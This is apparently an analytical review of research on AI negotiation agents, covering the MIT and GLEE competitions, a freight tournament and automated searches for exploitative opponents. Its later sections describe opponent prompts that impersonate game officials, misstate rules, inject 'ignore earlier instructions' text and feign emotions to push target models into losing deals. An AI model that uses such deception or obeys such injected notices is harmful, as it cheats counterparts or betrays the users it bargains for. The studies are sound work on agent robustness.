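None of this required a weakness in the opponent. Planning before an offer helps against any counterpart, and NegoMate's opponents also did reasonably well when they reached a deal with it. Planning may help reasoning models less than it helps GPT-4o-mini, which is not one. In PieArena, software that made models plan helped the weaker models most and GPT-5 only a little.

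### Warmth and dominance

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) announced the PNAS paper with the finding that warm agents consistently outperformed cold ones. To test this, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and separately for dominance, meaning assertiveness and firmness. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts independently and largely agreed with the model. The researchers then fitted the regression

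Y = β0 + β1 × warmth + β2 × dominance + ε

where Y is the agent's result in one negotiation. They ran it on all negotiations and again on only those that ended in a deal. The table multiplies their coefficients by 100, to give the predicted change in an agent's own result when its score rises from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

| Case | Average result | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
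|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +12 | −12 | −2* | +1* |
| Chair | $28 | +6 | −2* | +6 | +8 |
| Job contract | 1,634 points | +223 | −66 | +52* | +56 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +452 | −179 | −33* | +20* |

Warm agents earned more in every case, but only because they reached more deals, and they tended to get worse terms in those deals. For the chair sale, estimates in the first version of the paper imply a deal rate of about 55 percent for a prompt with no warmth and 73 percent for one with the maximum. Each side gains $40 on average from a completed sale, so the cold agent can expect about $22 per negotiation. If the warm agent gets $38 per sale, it can expect about $28, which accounts for the $6 difference in the table.

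Dominance mainly affected the terms of completed deals, and its benefit was clear in only two of the four cases. It could also prevent a deal that suited both sides. An agent named The Art of the Deal, whose prompt told it to lie and manipulate, refused to sell its chair for less than $140. The buyer, who could get one at the store for $120, walked away. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from this agent, so it struggled to claim value despite its aggression.

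An agent can be both warm and dominant, so a friendly manner doesn't show that it isn't exploiting the other side. The prompt for Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It told the agent to build rapport, then use whatever the other side revealed to get the most out of the deal. In one chair sale, the agent opened at $150 and settled at $126 with a small cushion included. The buyer, which had mentioned the $120 store price at the start, paid $6 above its reservation price and got only the cushion in return for the extra money.

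When the researchers added the opponent's traits to the regression, an agent gained more from meeting a warm opponent than from being warm itself. In the rental case, an agent gained 650 points across all talks from an opponent's maximum warmth and 455 from its own. An opponent's warmth also improved the agent's terms in completed deals in all four cases. Any opponent could therefore get better terms from an agent with a warm prompt, but the prompt still benefited its author because fewer talks failed.

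The evidence for a causal effect is limited because people chose how warm to make their prompts, and warm prompts may have been better written in other ways. For example, the prompt that asked for the worst possible negotiator scored zero on both warmth and dominance. Together, these traits explained at most about 1 percent of the variation in individual agents' earnings. The organisers had also reminded every agent that it could walk away, which makes failed talks more likely and so increases the value of warmth. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

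In the table sale, warmer agents earned more overall but less per completed deal. Entrants who looked mainly at the deals they had closed could easily have concluded that their agents needed to be tougher. After feedback from that sale, average warmth fell and average dominance rose among the 157 people whose prompts the researchers compared across the two rounds. The deal rate also fell, from 75 percent in the table sale to 68 percent in the chair sale, although the case and some of the entrants had changed too.

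## The GLEE Competition and agents fitted to recorded opponents

Entrants in the MIT competition knew that every opponent would run on the same model. Developers of agents for an open market cannot be sure of that, but they can study how earlier opponents behaved and choose offers that most of them would accept. Several teams prepared this way for a competition in August 2026, and some measured how much it helped.

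### Three games and a relative score

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) defined the three kinds of two-player game that the competition later used. In bargaining, the players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and their shares lose value with each round of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player's share loses 10 percent of its value each round. In negotiation, a seller and a buyer take turns proposing a price for one product, and delay doesn't reduce what either player gains. In persuasion, the price is fixed and only the seller knows whether each product is good. Over 20 rounds, the seller sends messages about the products and the buyer decides which ones to buy.

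The GLEE benchmark has 1,320 configurations, which vary the stakes, the number of rounds and what the players know about each other. Shapira and colleagues had 13 language models play more than 80,000 games, and 3,405 people also played against models. No model was best overall, and a model's results depended strongly on which model it faced. An agent should therefore, in principle, be able to profit from knowing its opponent.

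The GLEE Competition ran from 1 to 29 August 2026 and offered $6,000 in prizes. Agents played live against people, other entrants' agents and the organisers' own programs. The competition is part of a NeurIPS workshop, which the IAB Workshop's *The First Workshop on Interpreting Agent Behavior* lists for 11 December 2026. The evidence so far comes from entrants' own papers.

The scoring compares each payoff with other payoffs in the same configuration and role, then adjusts for the strength of the opponent. The result is a percentile p between 0 and 1. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, give the conversion to a rating for a single game:

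rating = 2000 + 8000 × (p − 0.5)

One percentile point is therefore worth 80 rating points, but rating points don't convert into money. Many players split the sum evenly, so an agent that gets $51 out of $100 instead of $49 overtakes everyone who settled for $50 and gains many rating points from an extra $2. A high rating also doesn't show how much the opponent lost.

### A demand rule fitted to the pool

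Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, describe an entry called sudsho, which followed fixed rules, took its messages from templates, and called no language model during play. Before setting its rules, they used 77,467 games from the public GLEE records to work out what players had typically earned in each configuration and role. During the competition, they added results from sudsho's own games. This was rehearsal against a population of opponents rather than one particular model.

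When sudsho proposes a division in bargaining, the most it demands for itself is

k = min(max(min(k_SPE, 0.70M), k_pool, 0.52M), 0.80M)

where M is the sum to divide. The other terms are:

- k_SPE is the proposer's share in equilibrium, when both players reason perfectly. If they know the number of rounds, sudsho works backwards from the last one. Otherwise it uses a formula by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, M(1 − d)/(1 − cd), where c is sudsho's discount factor and d is the opponent's. It first multiplies both factors by 0.97, to allow for the chance that the game ends.
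- 0.70M limits the equilibrium share, which can be extreme. If waiting costs sudsho nothing and costs the opponent 20 percent a round, the formula gives sudsho 91 percent of the money.
- k_pool is the target taken from recorded games. In early rounds it is a payoff that only a tenth of players in the same position exceeded. In later rounds it falls in steps to one that three quarters exceeded.
- 0.52M is a floor just above an even split.
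- 0.80M is a ceiling on the whole demand.

Suppose M is 100, both discount factors are 0.9, both players know this, and the pool target is 60. If the number of rounds is unknown, the adjusted discount factors are 0.873 and k_SPE is 53.4, which is below the cap of 70. The largest of 53.4, 60 and 52 is 60, which is below the ceiling of 80, so sudsho asks for 60 and offers 40.

With a known limit of 12 rounds, equilibrium is much less favourable to sudsho as the first proposer. The opponent makes the last offer and could claim all 100, so in round 11 it would refuse anything below 90, which leaves sudsho 10. Working back to round 1 in the same way gives sudsho a share of 37.8. The rule still produces a demand of 60, or 52 if there is no pool target.

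A perfectly rational opponent would refuse the 40, because waiting is worth about 62 to it. The demand works only because many opponents don't reason this way and settle near an even split. An early version of sudsho followed equilibrium more closely and opened below half in such games. Srivastava and Aqlan call this their largest design error, which they found by studying the records. Because the habit of settling near an even split is common across a broad population, an agent can exploit it without knowing who the opponent is.

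### What the fitting was worth

To measure the value of these rules, the researchers replayed 4,000 of sudsho's bargaining games from each of three periods at the end of August. The opponents in each period formed a frozen pool, so that different versions of sudsho could face the same opponents. Every opponent repeated its recorded offers and accepted any share above a fixed threshold, which the researchers estimated from the offers it had accepted and refused in the real game.

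Removing the bounds and the pool targets, along with related rules for accepting offers, lowered performance by 274 to 330 rating points per game, or about 3.4 to 4.1 percentile points. The loss was largest in the last period, 28 to 30 August. The researchers had last updated the targets on 27 August, so the benefit wasn't limited to the games that supplied them.

The table shows the results for that last period. The right-hand column includes only replays in which the opponent's recorded decisions determined all of its actions, so no estimate was needed.

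| Version of sudsho | Change in rating, all replays | Change, settled by the record |
|---|---|---|
| No bounds or pool targets | −330 | −429 |
| No other safeguards | −1,020 | 0 |
| Equilibrium play only | −2,006 | −678 |
| Even splits only | −1,074 | −603 |

The safeguards are rules such as minimum offers to different kinds of opponent. Their apparent value comes entirely from simulated opponents that stop conceding, so the figure of 1,020 is weak evidence of their value. The loss from pure equilibrium play is more credible, because much of it remains when the opponents' real decisions determine the outcome.

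A further test measured the effects of the pool targets and the fixed bounds separately. Removing only the targets and the acceptance rules based on them lowered the score by 88 points, with a margin of error of 28. Removing only the bounds made no clear difference, while removing both lowered the score by 343 points. The bounds alone therefore preserved about three quarters of the benefit. The bounds are a few round numbers, and someone who knew only that people and language models favor even splits could have guessed similar ones. The detailed records added about one percentile point.

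In a 45-hour live test, one copy of sudsho opened every bargaining game with an even split and accepted lower offers early on, while two other copies kept the normal bargaining rules. The modified copy scored 188 ± 60 fewer points per game than the other two, which differed from each other by 19 ± 74. Replaying the same modification against the frozen pools gave losses of 356 and 379, about twice the live figure. Srivastava and Aqlan warn that their replay may exaggerate effects in general, partly because frozen opponents can't react. If the replay also doubled the measured value of the bounds and targets, which they did not test live, the real value was about two percentile points.

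Even splits worked well in some games. When the players didn't know each other's discount factors or the number of rounds, opponents accepted 83 percent of opening offers of exactly half, but only 61 percent of offers of 48 percent. The final version of sudsho kept the even split for the configurations where it had done better.

### The final counter-offer

In price negotiation games where both sides knew each other's reservation prices and the number of rounds, sudsho waited until the next-to-last round and then named a price almost equal to the other side's limit. For example, a seller who values a product at 80 would ask for just under 120 from a buyer who values it at 120. Opponents accepted 670 of 738 such offers. After the researchers fixed the final rules, the median deal gave sudsho 99 percent of the agreement zone.

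Theoretical support for this tactic depends on what the other player can do next. The researchers call it the "final-counter gambit", which suggests that neither player can propose another price after it. If so, ordinary backward induction leads to the same demand, as it does for the last offers that Erdogan and colleagues studied, and a player could work it out without seeing any recorded games.

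Under the rules published in 2024, however, the two sides take turns naming a price, which the other side accepts or refuses. A seller who names a price in round 9 of 10 therefore leaves the last offer to the buyer. A buyer who reasoned backwards from the last round would refuse, offer slightly more than 80 in round 10 and keep nearly the whole zone. If the competition kept that sequence, the tactic is a poor one in theory, and buyers who accepted the seller's price made an expensive mistake.

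The researchers adopted the tactic after opponents had accepted it in all ten recorded attempts. That record was informative because people often refuse very uneven offers even when refusing costs them money, but it only confirmed that the tactic worked. The tactic later succeeded in 91 percent of attempts against a mixed pool, so anyone who used it without first testing it would have done about as well. The gain reflects a general weakness, though some people and simple programs in the pool may share it with language models.

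It also made little difference to sudsho's overall results. The agent played 117,280 games in total and did worst in negotiation. Its final negotiation rating was 1938, below the field's midpoint of 2000, because most of its negotiations involved hidden values and rule-based opponents that rarely accepted its counter-offers.

### A pool that keeps changing

Sudsho's overall rating was 2056. Its account finished 26th of 71 on the rating of a copy that did better than the original, because the GLEE Competition ranks each account by its best agent. (Other entrants' papers count the field differently.) Two copies that used the same bargaining rules throughout finished with bargaining ratings of 1987 and 2231. Ratings can therefore differ by more than 200 points without any difference in strategy, so the final standings are a poor measure of how much preparation helps.

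Galat and Rizoiu saw an even larger swing. The bargaining rating of their agent, Milton, reached 2431 on 29 August and then fell by nearly 400 within a day. Milton was still playing the same way, but its opponents had changed. Over an earlier 18-hour period, the same named opponents went from accepting 45 percent of near-equal offers to accepting 33 percent. Milton's forecasts worked best when the weight given to past games halved every four hours.

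Targets based on old games can therefore become outdated quickly, as Srivastava and Aqlan acknowledge. A commercial model that stays fixed for months would be easier to exploit than agents that competitors revise every day. The mixture of opponents also limits what sudsho's results can show about language models, because the published figures don't separate games against models from games against people or rule-based programs.

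Fitting an agent to the population produced one clear gain in live play. Galat and Rizoiu randomly assigned 21,168 negotiation games to use either a fixed concession schedule or prices based on what earlier opponents had accepted. The fitted prices raised the result by 7.1 percentile points, with most of the gain coming from games where both sides' values were public. In bargaining, a more detailed model that accounted for the offer an opponent had just rejected did slightly worse than the simpler model it was meant to replace. The detailed model had learned from games played while opponents were becoming tougher, so it asked for too little and accepted too many offers.

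Their persuasion experiment also shows why a seller's gain isn't always the buyer's loss. When buying every product at least breaks even on average, sellers that recommended everything sold 81 percent of their products, compared with 61 percent for honest sellers. Following these recommendations didn't lose buyers money on average, although honest recommendations would have served them better. When buying everything loses money, recommending everything reduced sales by about 7 percentage points, evidently because many buyers noticed that the recommendations were worthless.

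### Knowing the particular opponent

The evidence that knowing an individual opponent brings a further gain is weaker. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a structured summary of the opponent's actions so far in the game. Agents with the summary scored higher than agents without it, by 2.5 percentile points in bargaining, 1.9 in negotiation and 5.9 in persuasion. None of these differences was statistically significant, with 334 games of each type.

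*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) tested a similar idea on 11 artificial opponents. Arnold's agent normally estimated an opponent's patience, price limit or honesty from its moves. Replacing these estimates with fixed assumptions barely changed the results in bargaining or negotiation, and in persuasion the agent did better without the estimate. Arnold kept the persuasion estimate because it protected the agent from dishonest sellers in live games. Like Srivastava and Aqlan, Arnold found that equilibrium strategies lost money against real opponents and had to limit the bargaining demands they produced.

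An agent can nevertheless learn much about an opponent from a few games. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* trained a predictor on games between 13 language models and tested it on 91 agents that students had built on Gemini 2.5 Flash models. The score for predicting whether an agent would accept an offer runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. In bargaining, the best version scored 0.67 without any recorded games of the agent and 0.83 with 16 of them, so about half of its advantage over guessing came from knowing the particular agent. In price negotiation, one version scored 0.81 with no recorded games and 0.85 with 16, so it had nearly all of its advantage before seeing any of the agent's games.

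Nobody used these predictions to bargain against the students' agents, so their monetary value is unknown. Similar knowledge barely helped the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' car sale.

### The freight tournament

Specialised bargaining programs have also outperformed language models in a market with no human participants. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which carriers sell transport to shippers. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead, so an agent must both get a good price and be another agent's preferred partner.

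The researchers placed each of nine language models in a market with three programs on its own side. All four bargained with the same set of programs on the other side, and the researchers compared their earnings. The two strongest programs, OPT2 and ML2, earned more than the language models in 32 of 36 comparisons, and the other four were inconclusive. The language models got worse deals than the programs did from the same counterparts, but this doesn't show that OPT2 or ML2 exploited them, because the comparisons were between rivals on the same side of the market.

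OPT2 fits a straight line to the offers it has received so far, predicts the next one and chooses the price with the highest expected value, so it doesn't need recorded games. ML2 learned to imitate OPT2 from several hundred recorded negotiations, including games against three of the four opposing programs in the language-model test. As carriers, ML2 earned an average of $69 above the reference price and OPT2 earned $64. As shippers, OPT2 did slightly better. ML2's indirect experience of these opponents therefore gave it no obvious advantage, although a program trained to copy another may have little chance of surpassing it.

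In the main tournament, which had equal numbers of shippers and carriers, ML2 and OPT2 ranked first and third of nine programs as carriers but eighth and seventh, respectively, as shippers. Even as shippers, they beat the language models in 16 of 18 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which earned an average of $1,264 as a shipper, more than any other participant in the language-model test, though its lead over OPT2 and ML2 was not statistically significant.

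All nine language models were small or medium-sized open models, far weaker than the best models of 2026, and each had only one prompt. The largest DeepSeek model completed a deal in 2.5 percent of cases because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit on the researchers' single workstation, so its losses reflect slow hardware more than poor bargaining. The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation.

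The main tournament included a carrier program trained by reinforcement learning in separate one-to-one negotiations, where it never had to compete for customers. It completed deals in 62 percent of cases in the balanced market, but only 16 percent when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them. The simplest rule-based carrier stayed above 90 percent in both markets.

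## Opponents found by automated search against a fixed model

Entrants in the GLEE Competition prepared for a mix of opponents whose behaviour changed from day to day. Someone who expects to face one known model can prepare more directly, by having a program write tactics, test them on a copy of that model and keep the ones that earn the most. Because the copy never changes, the program can keep trying until something works.

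### How the search works

Wang and colleagues adapted a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which other researchers had developed to find prompts that break a chatbot's safety rules. Such methods usually need a language model to judge how well each attempt worked. Wang and colleagues dropped the judge and scored each attempt by the opponent's surplus. In every game the opponent was GPT-5.2, and the search changed only its prompt. The target's model and prompt stayed fixed. The search runs as follows:

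1. Start from an ordinary prompt for the opponent.
2. Write three variants of it that change how the opponent talks but not the format of its offers.
3. Play each variant against the target several times and average its surplus.
4. Keep the four variants with the highest averages and discard the rest.
5. Write three variants of each survivor and repeat, for five rounds in all. The best prompt of the final round is the result.

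The search tested at most 12 prompts per round and 60 in total. The researchers gave the program no list of attacks or description of manipulation. A prompt's score depended only on how much the opponent using it earned, whether that opponent lied or haggled politely.

The researchers then played the winning prompt in 20 new games, which were needed because the best of several dozen prompts had probably also been lucky. For comparison, they played the ordinary prompt 20 times against the same target. That prompt explained the game, told the opponent to maximise its own payoff and mentioned that it didn't need to reveal private information. Both prompts ran on GPT-5.2, so the difference in their results can't come from a better model. This difference is the total gain from tuning on the target, s(aT,T) − s(a0,T) in the notation of the first section.

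### Four games

The two sides could exchange messages in all four games, for up to ten turns.

- **Ultimatum bargaining.** The players divide 100. Each has a private cost of 30, which it pays only if they agree. The name usually refers to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but here both sides could make proposals.
- **First-price auction.** Two bidders each value an item at 30 and submit one sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and the loser pays nothing.
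- **Bilateral trade.** A buyer values a day's rental of a computer chip at 80, and it costs the seller 40 to provide. In the published examples, the opponent is the buyer.
- **Provision-point game.** Two contributors can fund a project that is worth 70 to each of them and needs 100 in total. Neither sees what the other has committed, and both get their money back if the total falls short.

In every game except the auction, the two sides can together gain at most 40, and either can guarantee itself zero by refusing to deal.

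### What the opponents gained

The table gives average surpluses in ultimatum bargaining. The last column is the target's own average against the tuned opponent.

| Target | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
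| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the opponent earned about half of the 40 available, so it was not exploiting the target. After the search, five of the six averages were above 40, which is possible only if the target accepts deals that are worse than walking away. To earn 65, the opponent has to take 95 of the 100, which leaves the target with 5 against a cost of 30, a loss of 25. GPT-OSS-120B apparently accepted this deal in all 20 games, since the confidence interval around the opponent's average of 65 has no width.

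GPT-5.2 refused a deal in about a third of its games and otherwise accepted terms nearly as bad as the weaker models did. The refusals lowered its opponent's average to slightly less than 40, which makes GPT-5.2 look like an exception. The two sides' surpluses add up to 40 in every completed deal and to zero when talks fail. Here the averages add up to only 26, so GPT-5.2 must have made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games. In those 13, the opponent earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20.

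The caption of the published table labels its confidence intervals as being for the increase in surplus, but they fit the final surplus. For Kimi-K2, the increase is 21.2, while the printed interval runs from 41.0 to 43.8. The mistake doesn't undermine the main result. Even for GPT-5.2, where the games varied most, the reported p-value for the increase is 0.006.

The increases range from 47 to 111 percent of the surplus at stake. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, replacing the worst buyer or seller with the best was worth only 25 to 28 percent, although the games differed.

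Some of the increase may come from learning the scenario. Both costs were 30 in every practice game and every scored game, so a prompt could raise the opponent's surplus from about 20 to 40 without any trickery, by pushing for the 70 that leaves the target with no surplus. This could account for almost all of the gain against Kimi-K2. Anything above 40 needs another explanation, because knowing the target's limit doesn't make the target agree to go below it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, 25 of the 44.5 points gained were above 40.

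Searches in the other three games gave similar results. Each cell shows the opponent's average surplus before and after.

| Target | Auction | Trade | Provision-point game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 to 29.2 | 29.1 to 60.3 | 14.5 to 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 to 20.5 | 25.7 to 48.8 | 21.0 to 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 to 24.1 | 24.6 to 48.5 | 17.3 to 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 to 27.6 | 24.8 to 45.3 | 16.0 to 37.8 |
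| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 to 27.4 | 19.7 to 40.5 | 19.8 to 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 to 16.8 | 17.9 to 36.8 | 16.5 to 31.3 |

In the provision-point game, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it, while the opponent paid nothing. In the trade, it rented out the chip for about 20 on average, half of what the rental cost it. In the auction, it gave up a chance to profit but didn't lose money, because a losing bidder gets zero. The surplus of 29.2 means that the opponent won while paying less than 1, so GPT-OSS-120B must have bid almost nothing for an item it valued at 30.

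GPT-5.2 was the hardest model to exploit in three of the four games, and Kimi-K2 was the hardest in the provision-point game. That fits the earlier finding that stronger models accept fewer loss-making deals. But GPT-5.2 still lost to prepared opponents. Its talks without one ended in a nearly even split, so a user could not have predicted those losses from them.

### The tactics

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponents' messages by similarity, which gave 21 groups across the four games, and had a language model label them. Familiar tactics include mentioning a cheaper supplier and a deadline, asking outright for the lowest acceptable price, and opening with an extreme price, which also works without any practice. A few groups are ordinary bargaining, such as proposing an even split.

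The remaining tactics are forms of dishonesty that few human negotiators would try. The opponent poses as an official running the game and announces that a lopsided deal is the default. It invents penalties for haggling too long. It also misstates the rules, claiming, for example, that the screen shows the two shares reversed or that only very low bids are valid. The published offer accompanying the screen claim is a 95 to 5 split, the same split GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

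The paper's examples poorly fit its claim that the opponents relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection. In about half of the groups, the opponent speaks as an official or as the game's software, and several of those messages are plain prompt injections that tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions. The paper also doesn't report the size of each group, so readers can't tell how common each tactic was or which tactic beat which target.

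Clearly marking the other side's messages might have helped in the MIT competition. It would probably also make these false notices less effective, but it wouldn't protect against an extreme opening price.

### Whether the tactics needed this target

Wang and colleagues tested each tuned opponent only against the model it had practised on, so they measured the total gain but not how much of it transfers to other models. For each game, they already had six tuned opponents and six targets, so testing the remaining 30 pairings would have taken 600 matches at 20 per pairing.

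Other evidence suggests that much of the gain would have carried over. The two targets that lost most in ultimatum bargaining, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, are larger relatives of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, which often followed handwritten prompt injections in the Microsoft marketplace. If the larger models have the same weakness, a person could have exploited them with a plausible fake notice on the first or second attempt. The false notices also appeared in all four games, which would be odd if each depended on a quirk of one model.

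The comparison with an ordinary prompt can't show how much the search added, because the unprepared opponent had not been told to lie. A more useful baseline would be an unprepared opponent told to impersonate an official. If that opponent earned 60 from GPT-OSS-120B, the search added almost nothing, but if it earned 25, the exact wording mattered and had to be found by practice.

The evidence that rehearsal matters is stronger for GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2, which none of the handwritten tests covered. GPT-5.2 still refused about a third of the time after the search had tried dozens of prompts, so finding any prompt that got it to accept a loss may have required some searching.

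### Emotions that work on one seller and not on another

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found signs of weaknesses that do differ between models. It searched over the emotions a buyer displays and left the rest of the buyer's prompt unchanged. Before each message, the software tells the buyer's model that it feels angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad, surprised or neutral. The software chooses each emotion using a table of probabilities that depend on the previous emotion.

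The search imitates breeding. It starts with random sequences of emotions and plays each one against the seller. A sequence that leads to a deal earns a reward proportional to

savings / (1 + log(number of rounds))

and one that doesn't earns nothing. The program then favours the sequences with the highest rewards, splices pairs of them together, changes a few emotions at random and plays again, usually for five generations. Only the buyer evolved. The seller had an ordinary prompt throughout, and the evolved buyer was scored against the same seller on which it had practised. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both roles, which gave nine pairings, and each pairing bargained over 20 items from Craigslist priced between $50 and $5,000.

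In all nine pairings, the evolved buyers saved more than both buyers without emotional prompts and buyers with one fixed emotion. Long and colleagues show these gains only in a bar chart, but they give figures for how savings changed during the search. The buyer saved 11.4 percent of the seller's opening price after one generation, 35.4 percent after three and 41.7 percent after five. Five more generations did not increase the savings. Since the emotion sequences were random at the start, the low first figure suggests that changing emotions often was not enough on its own.

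These savings are discounts from the seller's opening price, so a seller that opened high may have lost little. The "negotiation power" score in AgoraBench has the same flaw. There was also no test against a different seller.

The buyers with a fixed emotion come closer to testing whether tactics transfer between models. They were not produced by search, yet negative emotions such as anger often beat the plain prompt. The effect of each emotion depended on the seller. GPT-5-mini made larger concessions to anger and disgust and was hardly affected by sadness and fear, while DeepSeek-V3.1 was more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely moved for any single emotion, although the evolved sequences still got better prices from it. A buyer optimized against GPT-5-mini might therefore use anger against DeepSeek-V3.1 and gain much less. The size of that difference is unclear, because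 each pairing covered only 20 items and the paper doesn't print the numbers.

The paper also attributes sellers' threats of price rises and false claims about demand to the evolution. No seller evolved in these experiments, so those tactics must have come from the sellers' unmodified models.

### What knowledge of one opponent adds

Bianchi and colleagues found that instructing an agent to feign desperation raised its payoff. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* tests whether such a prompt is a good choice against every opponent. The researchers added five prompts to the "cunning" and "desperate" ones: fully rational, fair-minded, emotional, tit-for-tat, and one that has the agent brainstorm several strategies before choosing. They played all seven against all seven in a sale, trying each prompt as buyer and as seller, and moving first and second. No prompt did best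 against all the others. An opponent that already knows the model can therefore still gain by learning its target's instructions.

Agents don't learn this well on their own. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 sales games in a row with a full record of the earlier ones, the average result in the last five games was about the same as in the first five for most pairings of prompts.

The researchers then built an agent that rehearses in the middle of a negotiation. On each turn it does the following:

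1. A second language model reads the record of earlier games, summarises the opponent's habits and prepares to play its part.
2. The agent drafts five different strategies and a next move for each.
3. For every draft, it plays out the rest of the negotiation against the imitation.
4. It makes the move that led to the best simulated result.

This works even if the opponent's model is not public. A few past deals with the opponent are enough to start imitating it, and the imitation's predictions became more accurate as the record of deals grew.

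In the sale, the item cost the seller 43 and the buyer could spend up to 63, which left 20 to divide between them. The opponent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows each agent's gain over its ordinary version under two methods of choosing among its drafts. In the middle column, a language model picked the draft it judged best. In the right-hand column, the agent chose by playing the drafts out against the imitation.

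| Agent and role | Judged by a model | Played out against the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3, buyer | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +10.6 | +14.7 |

The published table has no units. The figures are most likely percentages of the 20 at stake, because a seller could hardly gain 18.5 out of 20 in money. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 3.1.

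For Claude and Qwen as sellers, nearly all of the gain came from thinking of several moves and picking a good one. Imitating the opponent added less than one point for these sellers, but about 6 points for the Qwen and Llama buyers, which is more than the margins. This is one of the few experiments that comes close to separating general skill from knowledge of the opponent, though the separation is imperfect because the judging model may also have used the record. Knowledge of the opponent accounts for most of the gain in some rows and almost none in others.

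The buyer also kept its advantage when the seller's cost changed at the start of every game, so it can't have been relying on a memorised price, as it could have with the fixed costs of 30 in ultimatum bargaining. In a second game, where the two sides traded resources, the joint gain was highest when both used the method, so a better-informed opponent does not always leave the other side worse off.

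Foster fitted opponents to half of each model's choices in matching pennies. Against the other half, these opponents earned 16 to 56 percent more than the equilibrium payoff. When the models could draw random numbers, the gain fell to between 4 and 14 percent against four of them and was indistinguishable from zero against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

### A counterpart that can't be talked into a loss

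Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, aimed an automated search at a counterpart that words can't influence. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, an agent haggles over one price with a program that follows formulas. When the program is selling, for example, it sets each new price at

last price − λ × (last price − its limit) + noise

where λ is the share of the remaining distance that it concedes. That share depends on its urgency, its temperament and how much the agent has been conceding. GPT-5.2 turns the program's decisions into sentences, but nothing the agent writes in reply affects the price, and the program never accepts an offer beyond its limit.

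The agent ran on GPT-5 and started with three short pieces of advice, which a method called GEPA improved. Claude Opus 4.6 read the results of practice negotiations and rewrote the advice, and the program kept the versions that scored well. The agent's score was the share of the agreement zone it captured, or 1 for walking away when there was no zone, minus a deduction for breaking important rules. Practice used 72 negotiations, and the final test used 1,800 others.

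In the final test, surplus capture rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38 percent of the gap to a calculated ideal player that knows the program's private details. On a smaller set of 144 negotiations, the search closed only 25 percent of the gap. A third of the test negotiations had no agreement zone, and if the agent's results there didn't change, it captured about 15 percentage points more of the surplus in the rest. It did so partly by being more selective, as its deal rate fell by about 7 points but it got more from the deals it made.

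The improved advice is mostly what a negotiation course would teach. The agent should open about a fifth of the way into the price range from its most favorable end, concede in small, shrinking steps, and hold firm near its limit. One part reflects practice with this program, a warning that the opening offer matters a great deal because many of the program's negotiations end within a round or two. The same program was used for both practice and testing, so nobody knows how well the advice would work elsewhere, but most of it looks useful against any counterpart.

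A gain of 15 points is small next to the 47 to 111 percent in ultimatum bargaining, though the comparison is rough because the starting agents, search methods and games all differed. The obvious difference is that language models, unlike this program, can be persuaded to accept a loss. Wang and colleagues' opponents seem to have made most of their gains by exploiting that weakness rather than by finding a better sequence of prices.

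TERMS-Bench also shows how much a perfect description of the counterpart would help the agent. Zhang and colleagues put more and more information about the program into the agent's prompt and turned its messages off. The table gives the average percentage of the agreement zone that the agent captured, counting failed talks as zero.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
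| Nothing about the program | 55.8 | 20.1 |
| Its formulas | 61.0 | 16.5 |
| Its formulas, behaviour type, urgency and temperament | 63.6 | 14.5 |
| All of these and its price limit | 96.7 | 18.2 |

Given the formulas, GPT-5 knew how the program made decisions more exactly than it could have learned from any amount of practice, and it gained 5 points. It gained another 33 when it also learned the price limit. GPT-4o-mini did not benefit even from having both. The result suggests that a user could lose more by leaking a price limit than by revealing which model is bargaining, at least when the agent respects the limit. However, an agent with time to run thousands of trials might have gained more from the formulas.

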